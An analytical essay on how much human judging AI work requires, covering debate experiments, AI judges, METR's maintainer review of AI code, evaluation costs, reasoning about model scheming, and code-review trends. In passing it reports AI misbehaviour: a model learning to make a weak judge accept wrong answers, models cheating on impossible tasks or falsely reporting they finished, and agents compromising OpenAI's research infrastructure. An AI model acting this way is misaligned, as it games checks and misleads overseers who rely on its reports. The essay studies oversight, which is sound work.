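Debate also reduces the judging for each piece of work, but not the number of pieces. If each of the 1,000 decisions in the earlier example led to one dispute that took her five minutes to judge, she would spend 83 hours on them, compared with the two and a half she spent before. To save time, she would have to judge only a sample of the debates or rely on debaters already trained on other people's judgments.

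### Whether people judge the last step correctly

The theorems show that a winning strategy exists for the honest side, but AI systems have to learn it from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know the judge's standard in advance. It constructs problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 20, ten wrong verdicts could cause something like 200 mistakes. When a model learns from ordinary labelled examples, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less harm in practical tasks. Still, if people give very few judgments, each one has to be reliable.

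Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily rhetoric sways human judges. They had 369 people each read an AI debate about which of two suspects committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early fact that readers would hold on to. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The study was too small to confirm an effect for any one technique.

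The researchers kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect. But training selects in much the same way, because a system rewarded for winning will keep whatever persuades the judge. The participants also had to decide a whole case, and rhetoric might have less effect on a narrow question about one step.

Debate did improve people's accuracy in a study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The 507 participants judged little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and about half started with a false belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned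 a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

Debate helped people correct themselves, but their accuracy of 57.6% was not far above guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to rule out a true accuracy of 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help. Accuracy reached 75% when the researchers counted only judgments made with at least 85% confidence, but that meant discarding nearly three quarters of the judgments.

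These figures fall far short of one reliable check per task. If each judge were right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 65 people to be right 95% of the time. Even 65 would be too few if the same rhetoric misled many of them. However, neither experiment used cross-examination. The judges read a whole exchange and decided who was right overall, so the results are weak evidence about how well people would judge a single disputed step.

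### Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI

Developers could avoid human judgments by having an older, weaker AI model judge debates between newer ones. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop might be due to chance, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models had enough knowledge of the topics to be more accurate before the debate than people were after it.

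Shared errors were a problem for panels of AI judges, as they are for panels of AI graders. When a panel's seven judges came from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all seven were copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly after discussion, and judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than an incorrect one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Its experiments covered five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge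 tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds for people too, better AI critics will help human judges only while those judges can check the critics' objections.

A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Stopping after one critique would save time, but the result also means that these debates weren't narrowing a large dispute to a small one, as the theorems describe.

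Debate can also make a weak judge harder to fool during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge and no human judgments. Without a critic, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training against the true answers (77.3%). Debate also kept accuracy near its peak for much longer, which matters more in practice because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

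This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the answer was right. The limit stopped this, but it also leaves the critic little room to explain a fault that is hard to describe briefly.

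## What longer and more open-ended work adds to the human part

Rubrics, AI graders and debates can reduce how much human judging a given piece of work needs. People may still have more to judge, because they give better models bigger and vaguer jobs. A manager who got a useful absence report last year asks for a shift planner this year, and next year she may ask for a staffing plan that keeps every site open without wearing anyone out.

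### Why a bigger job can leave more to judge

Checks don't cover everything that makes work good. Suppose each thing they leave out has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. A short report might have five such things, and all five will be right about 90% of the time, so the manager could reasonably accept it unread if mistakes would do little harm. A year's staffing plan might have fifty, and all of them will be right only about 36% of the time, so she has to read it even though each one is no more likely to be wrong than in the report.

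That is enough to make the total residue grow, but its share grows only if the things that checks miss increase faster than the things they cover. This could happen because the parts of a big job can clash, and going from 10 parts to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950. For example, a warehouse's rota and holiday rules may each be sensible but together leave nobody to unload lorries in August. Still, a program can test many combinations, and good design keeps most parts from affecting each other, so the share doesn't have to grow for this reason.

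Vague requests also require people to judge how the AI system interpreted them. If a manager asks for a shift plan that avoids "wearing anyone out", the system could limit overtime, night shifts or last-minute changes, and each option favours different employees. The manager has to notice that the system made a choice before she can disagree with it. A longer plan contains more of these choices and makes each one harder to spot.

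The argument that the human part grows applies to work whose quality no short specification captures, which seems to include most of what firms order. Size alone doesn't make the human part grow. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is enormous, but people only have to check its short statement and definitions.

Uneven progress could make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. The research group cautions that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. If it hasn't, firms will hand over larger jobs because models do the checkable parts well, while the other parts improve more slowly.

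### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

In a March 2026 study, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how much automatic checks miss. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A program scores a model's solution by running tests on the changed code. In real projects, the maintainers (the programmers in charge) also read a change before they accept it.

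METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 of the problems. METR asked them to accept each change or request revisions, as they would in real life, and didn't tell them which changes were AI-written. For the main results, METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. A small check supported this assumption. Maintainers looked at 31 failed changes across 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

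The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of them this time, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted got an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, adjusted acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the score from the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the projects. This is strong evidence that passing the tests was not enough to make these models' changes acceptable.

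Whether the gap was growing is much less clear. METR compared older models with newer ones and estimated the trend in several ways.

| Results included | Growth of the gap, in points a year | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All models, not adjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
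| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The main estimate has a standard error of 5.5, so it is compatible with anything from the gap narrowing slightly to the gap growing by 20 points a year. When METR counted only the models that led the field at their release, the gap could have been growing or shrinking. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to shrink.

The unadjusted figure is misleading, though it looks more convincing. If AI changes became exactly as good as the human ones, all of them would pass the tests but the maintainers would still accept only 68%, leaving an unadjusted gap of 32 points.

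The study also provides little evidence about longer work, because the human-written changes in its sample altered about 17 lines of code on average. Changes in an earlier METR study averaged more than 500 lines, but that study covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Testing the argument for growth properly would require the same maintainers to review short and long changes by the same model.

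Some of the rejections may be easy to prevent. The maintainers gave a main reason for each, which could be that the change didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Most of the improvement between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. An AI grader with the project's style guide could probably catch many code quality faults, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of them. METR also gave the models one attempt with no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review.

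The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the study doesn't show how often maintainers would reject changes by today's models. It is still useful for measuring how far a test score can overstate quality. A model's *time horizon* is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers would accept the change.

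A smaller gap would not necessarily save maintainers any time. If nothing distinguishes the unacceptable changes from the others that pass the tests, a maintainer has to read them all, whether half are unacceptable or a fifth. She can stop reading every change only when failures are rare enough for the project to tolerate, or when an AI grader can pick out the suspicious ones. The human part could therefore stay the same through years of improvement and then fall suddenly.

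More recent figures from inside AI companies also show lower performance on real work than on tests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark scores imply. The implied length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam finds that the difference is growing.

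Those ratios overstate how much the checks themselves miss. The implied lengths are extrapolated from a general index of test scores, and models may fail at real tasks for many other reasons, such as not knowing how a company's systems fit together. Still, the ratios are a good reason not to use a test score to decide how much of a model's work on a real job a person can leave unread.

### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

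Programs can check part of a software change, but they can't check some other kinds of work at all. METR included tasks of this kind in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

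Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports two results for the design task that are hard to reconcile. METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design may be able to meet the bar without being useful, or the results may describe different batches of designs. Either way, the models have improved, but people can't yet use their designs without checking them carefully.

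An all-or-nothing verdict can hide improvement, as can the pass-or-fail marks in *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*. The designs could be nearly good enough even if "none was useful".

Models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release to help assess whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic.

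A model that scores arguments badly is a poor AI grader, so people have to keep doing that judging. The effect on how much judging people do is less obvious when a model designs evaluations badly, because designing them is producing work, not grading it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher spends 30 minutes reading each AI-designed evaluation. If one in twenty is useful, she spends ten hours for each useful design. If half are useful, she spends one hour. The faults in better designs may be harder to find, so suppose that each now takes two hours to read. She then spends four hours for each useful design, which is still less than half of the original ten. In general, if each design takes t hours to read and a fraction p are useful, she spends t/p hours for each useful one. This time can fall as AI gets better at designing evaluations, even if AI graders don't improve.

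But her total judging time may grow as models improve. While nearly all their designs are useless, she will sensibly stop asking for them and have nothing to judge. Once the designs are good enough to use, it becomes worth ordering them by the hundred, and judging a hundred at two hours each would take her five weeks. So people may start to have a lot to judge just when models become good enough to use.

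Research proposals raise the same problem. Anthropic's comparison of pairs of proposals also tested whether models could judge them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 70%.

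The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and his co-authors then kept only the scores held with "strong" confidence. Without discussion or filtering, agreement on ordinary proposals would probably be lower. One expert's verdict can be enough to test an AI grader on a crisp task, but a task like this one may require several experts and a meeting to reach a verdict worth comparing with the grader's, so each human judgment takes more hours.

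AI is improving faster at some parts of open-ended work than at others. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested models against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. A research group could therefore have a person choose the question and an AI system design the study. People would then make only a few decisions, though important ones. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses which contend that AI's taste in experiments already exceeds that of human experts. These findings may differ because of the field or how people score taste, so it is too early to say that choosing questions will stay a human job.

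### What it costs to test models on longer tasks

People also have to find out how far they can trust a model, and this gets more expensive as tasks get longer. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. To time two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, METR would need 3,200 hours of specialists' work, which could easily cost more than $1 million. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, had cost $100,000.

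If tasks have to get longer as models improve, the hours of human work grow quickly. On METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled about every four months. At that rate, tasks would have to be eight times as long after a year, and a set of 50 would take people 25,600 hours. A tester could save most of those hours by estimating how long people would take instead of timing them, but would then have to trust the estimate.

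*You're gonna need a bigger boat* disputes that cost is the obstacle. It argues that METR has the money and can easily fix the shortage by adding longer tasks, and that tasks of between 16 hours and five days would be enough for the near future. This is plausible for one organisation and one round of tests. A million dollars is little compared with what AI companies spend, and everybody who uses the tested models benefits. Even 25,600 hours comes to only a few seconds per user when divided among millions of users.

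Time may be a bigger problem than money. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, leading models' success rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A test that takes a year to build could be nearly useless by the time it is ready. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do more than 80% of METR's tasks, which left too few failures to measure its limits. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the upper end of the estimated range was 60 hours.

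Most of these hours aren't strictly part of the human part of judging AI work, because the people who time a task are doing the work themselves. But without those hours, testers who run out of automatic checks may fall back on a small amount of human judgment that outsiders can't verify. When Opus 4.6 did too well on Anthropic's own tests for them to rule out a higher level of risk, the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. They said no. Collecting 16 opinions takes very little time, but the question was fuzzy and the researchers' employer wanted to release the model.

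### When many results have to add up to one decision

Bowkis and colleagues make the most developed argument that AI work will get harder to judge. They consider a plan in which AI agents help make the next generation of agents safe. At each step, agents and people produce research about the next model, and somebody has to combine it into an estimate of how likely that model is to be *scheming*, which means pursuing a hidden goal. As the agents improve, people do less of the research, until their role is like that of a funding body evaluating the work it has funded.

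Several things could make errors in this research harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a file a name like "scheming test", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much research that people have to review it in a hurry. Finally, a sound argument about a very capable model may use concepts that people can't follow, so they can't judge it.

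There is some evidence that this has begun. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing them in 29% of samples. Such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. But the researchers acknowledge that people can still catch many current errors fairly easily. They predict that errors will become harder to catch, but offer no measurements of this over time.

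Their argument about combining results applies even when every result is correct within its own scope. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next model is scheming, and agents write ten papers about it. Each paper would reach a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model is safe and 45% of the time if it is scheming. If all ten are reassuring and the papers are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming, and the probability drops to about 0.1%.

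Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is, the papers will be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 20%, 200 times as high. These figures are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues use the example of ten papers with an unnoticed shared assumption.

A person who carefully checked each paper would find nothing wrong. She would do better to spend all her time on the theory the papers share, but she would first have to discover that they share an assumption. Some links are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique, but others may come from the agents' common training. The number of human judgments can therefore be very small while the one that matters is extremely hard, and neither a count of judgments nor a residue share would measure that difficulty.

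If people read only the few papers that an agent judged most important, they would have to trust its choice. Splitting the question into smaller ones, as in a debate, helps only if people can judge the smaller questions better than the whole. One of them might be how much we can learn about a large model from an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned one, and experts could easily disagree about that. Existing methods also assume that the answers are easy to combine, which isn't true when their uncertainties are linked. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Another agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from these studies alone. If it succeeded, people would have much less to read.

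How much of this applies outside AI safety depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In most fields people find errors later, through further research or because something goes wrong. If the manager's staffing plan leaves the warehouse short in August, she will find out then and change it, so she has less to judge beforehand. Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on finding errors later with a dangerous AI system, because the first serious error might be a catastrophe. For ordinary work, the difficulty of combining evidence adds less to the human part, except in decisions that a firm can't reverse.

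### Stronger models also find more flaws

More capable models can also help people judge. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The company had recommended that benchmark after finding that SWE-bench Verified, the set used in METR's study, no longer gave useful results. The audit found that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. In other tasks, the instructions left out requirements or pointed models towards the wrong behaviour.

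An automatic filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each of these several times. They could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study how models had failed. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and identified 249 as broken.

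OpenAI concludes that flaws in evaluations are easier to detect than they were even recently, because models can inspect tests and instructions in more depth than used to be affordable. The audit supports this for faults that someone can confirm by running code. The engineers did 1,430 reviews, while the researcher working with agents made only one decision per task and found about 80% as many broken tasks.

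The agents were weakest at finding tests that check too little, the fault that matters most for the argument about growth. The engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. The agents may have found fewer of these tests because a weak test lets bad work through without any sign of trouble, while a test that is too strict rejects good solutions and so produces failures an agent can investigate. OpenAI doesn't give a reason.

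The audit could also have missed faults. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had marked, so neither count includes broken tasks among the other 445. If engineers reviewed a random 50 of those, OpenAI could roughly estimate how many of the 445 are broken.

OpenAI has shown that current models save a lot of human work in finding flaws in programming tests, but not that they can find the flaws people overlook. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect such flaws in open-ended research, but haven't shown that they are becoming more common or harder to find. Both could be right, because judging software tests is much more clear-cut than making an overall judgment of safety. OpenAI responded by withdrawing its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and asking for new tests written by experienced developers, which would take more human work at the start.

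Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could give non-experts a task that is hard for them to judge but easy for a specialist, and see whether AI help brings their verdicts closer to the specialist's. They could also use research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the right conclusions are known but aren't in that data. If stronger models helped people find more of the errors on such tasks, that would be good evidence against the argument for growth. If people became more confident but no more accurate, that would support the worry that AI work is getting harder to judge.

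## What people have stopped checking, and what that shows

Until researchers run such experiments, the best evidence comes from records of what people check at work. These records show how much judgment people gave, but not how much the work needed. If a manager read 28 of the 30 items sent to her in January and only 12 in June, the work may have needed her less, or she may have got tired of reading.

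### Telling less need from less care

The easiest thing to measure is how often people later undo work they had approved. If the manager approves bad changes to the absence software without checking them properly, her firm will have to reverse some of them. But this measure misses faults that nobody notices, and programmers often repair a bad change instead of undoing it. The share of changes that people undo can also fall while the number rises, because the total number of changes is growing faster.

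Counting defects found after release captures more of the damage, including faults that someone quietly repaired. But these defects can take months to appear, and it may be hard to trace a wrong figure in December to an approval in June.

Blind re-review answers the question more directly. Experts judge similar samples of read and unread work without knowing which is which. The read sample provides a baseline, because experts will reject some acceptable work too, just as METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had already accepted. If the manager's experts reject 30 of 100 unread items and 28 of 100 that she read, her reading probably made little difference. If they reject 50 of the unread items instead, she has been letting bad work through.

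Looking back at whether oversight worked takes a lot of expert time. Chan and colleagues rate it the most laborious of the five ways they list for companies to track oversight. That may be why most published figures are about output and approvals.

### What AI companies have handed over

The best-known figures are about who writes the code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) draws on Anthropic's October securities filing. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the filing, and daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put the increase for the typical engineer at eight times in the second quarter, and warned that lines of code almost certainly overstate productivity gains. The two figures may differ partly because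 a few engineers running many agents can raise the average without changing the typical engineer's output.

Neither figure measures checking. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work, so they may still do much of the judging even though they have handed over the writing. But an engineer who read every line would have to read many times as much code as in 2024, so engineers are almost certainly reading a smaller share of it.

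In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so its accuracy depends on how well those models can tell who led a piece of research.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), comes closer to measuring how much people check. It looked at Claude Code, a programming agent that asks the user to approve its actions unless they turn on automatic approval. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new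 users.

A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she has less reason to interrupt. Experienced users seem to have replaced approving every step with watching and interrupting. Someone who counted only approvals would see them checking less and miss the interruptions. But the comparison is between different users, and those who kept using the tool may have trusted it more from the start.

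OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. Even if the researchers had done nothing but watch agents, they could have given each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes of attention. People still steered the longer tasks. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

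OpenAI published further figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). An average across such different tasks is a poor guide to what people can leave unchecked. Even when agents finished without help, somebody or something had to decide whether they had succeeded. In the September report, an AI classifier did this.

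A late discovery can also reverse a trend, as it did at OpenAI. In July the company found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and extended its monitoring. It had evidently been checking too little before then, though nobody could have learned this from figures on agents' working time.

Outsiders can't easily find out which explanation fits an AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted, to avoid helping other developers, most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who have seen it are uncertain.

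### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of what happens to checking comes from an ordinary software company, where the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes there from January 2024 to April 2026.

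Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for other events at the company. Code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other events overlapped with that rise, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI use was linked to a 1.46-fold increase. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

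The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The first two columns below come from He and colleagues. The last column combines their figures with the 3.1-fold growth in changes and is approximate, since the starting dates may not match exactly.

| How the change was reviewed | Share at the start | Share at the end | Growth in number |
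| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By a person | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
| By a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| By no person | 11% | 32% | 9 times |
| By an AI reviewer | 19% | 84% | 14 times |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold, so the share reviewed by people fell. Silent approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a change without writing anything, stayed at about half of all changes. Almost all of the fall in that share was therefore in reviews with comments, which are the most likely to involve careful reading.

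The data on reversals is somewhat reassuring. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and it would probably have risen if the company had started to let through much worse code. Reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while total changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

Bug fixes per developer rose by 2.6 times, faster than other changes, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. To look for new faults, they checked what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written change. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix than after merging other changes, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by nearly the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than especially busy fixing what they had just merged.

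He and his colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, and that they can't rule out slower damage. That seems right. They had no data on incidents, and nobody blindly re-reviewed the changes that people had skipped. The company itself also labelled which changes were AI-written, and it may have used AI more for safe ones. The study therefore shows that much of the skipped review wasn't preventing obvious disasters, but not how much of it was unnecessary.

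### How far review limits output

Human review slowed the company down until it let some work bypass the reviewers. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The same threshold for all changes recovered sooner because more of them skipped human review.

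If the company had still required a human comment on 39% of changes, and reviewers had commented on only as many changes as they actually did, total output could have grown to 1.7 times its earlier level instead of 3.1 times. Reviewers might have worked faster under such a rule, or the company might have trained more of them, but by this rough estimate, nearly two thirds of the growth depended on commenting on a smaller share of the work.

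At other companies, work seems to pile up somewhere between writing code and shipping it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same teams, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

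Review could explain part of this gap, but so could testing, disagreements about what to build, or unnecessary code. Releases may also have become larger. More reviewers would help only if finished changes were waiting for review. If users don't want more software, faster review would produce releases that few people download. He and colleagues counted merged changes, which come before release, so the doubling they found is compatible with a much smaller rise in what reaches customers.

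Older figures show a similar delay. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 study of over 10,000 developers by the software company Faros AI. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, while review time rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%. These figures imply that bugs per change fell by about 45%. That fall matters to a manager deciding whether changes need as much review as before, but her customers still met more bugs in total.

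Developers now use AI to review code as well as to write it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that a person then checked, and between 13% and 23% let it comment on its own. Most of these uses help a person judge the code, and they may let that person judge more changes in the same time. Interviews suggested that developers took up AI review because they had too many changes to read.

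Human review has declined most among people who use many agents. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. They counted a change as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it. The review rate stayed at about 80% for changes without visible AI use. It was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably caused it.

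For people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% for the same kind of contributor in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents explain at most the further drop of about 20 points. Some of these people may be trusted experts whose work needs little review. Review rates can't show whether this is so, and they also miss any reading that leaves no formal record.

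Checking can move to someone else without becoming less necessary. In *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, Southern (2026) reports that Shopify's CEO, Tobi Lütke, complained about unreviewed AI output landing on colleagues. Southern also points to rising demand for AI clean-up work on freelance marketplaces. If a manager forwards an unread staffing plan to twelve team leaders and each spends ten minutes finding the same mistake, the firm spends two hours on checking that a log of her own time doesn't show.

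### When better checks leave fewer people able to check

Even if a blind re-review finds that people could skip most of their checks without letting through more bad work, they may still need to do some of them to stay able to check when the automatic checks fail. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that has to decide how much of this ability to keep.

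The model uses d′, a standard measure of how well somebody can tell bad work from good. If each piece of work gives a checker some level of suspicion, d′ is the gap between the average levels for bad and good work, in standard deviations. The square of d′ is the sum of what each source of evidence contributes:

d′² = B + K + G

Here B is what people can detect without special training, K is what trained reviewers contribute, and G is what the automated checker contributes. In the numerical example, B is 0.25 and G falls to zero when the checker fails. Reviewers wrongly flag 5% of good work, so they catch a fraction Φ(d′ − 1.645) of errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

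This formula shows why a firm with a good checker would train fewer people. With a weak checker (G = 2.25), raising K from 0 to 1 increases the share of errors caught from about 47% to 59%. With a strong one (G = 16), the same training increases it from 99.1% to 99.4%. The training costs the same in both cases, so it is much less worthwhile while the strong checker is working.

Gan and Gan then calculate how much skill the organisation would keep if it minimised its total costs over time. These results come from the model, not from measurements of real firms.

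| Automated checker | Skill kept (K) | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker foresees that skills will fade, knows that the checker may fail, and pays for all the harm from missed errors, so its reliance on the checker isn't careless. Over a long period it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker, and its total costs are lower. But during checker failures it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other organisation. If it had to keep enough skill to catch at least half of the errors during any failure, its costs would rise by about 15%.

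The result assumes that skill fades without practice and that practice slows work down because it means doing the work by hand. It also assumes that human skill adds something while the checker is working, and that a better checker makes that contribution less valuable. This last assumption could fail if a strong tool produces findings that only an expert can interpret, in which case the firm might want more experts.

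The model also assumes that everybody knows when the checker has failed. In practice, the checker might stop catching one kind of error without anyone noticing, and then nobody would start retraining. Gan and Gan recommend testing the checker regularly on fresh cases, including ones with planted errors, and testing reviewers with and without its help.

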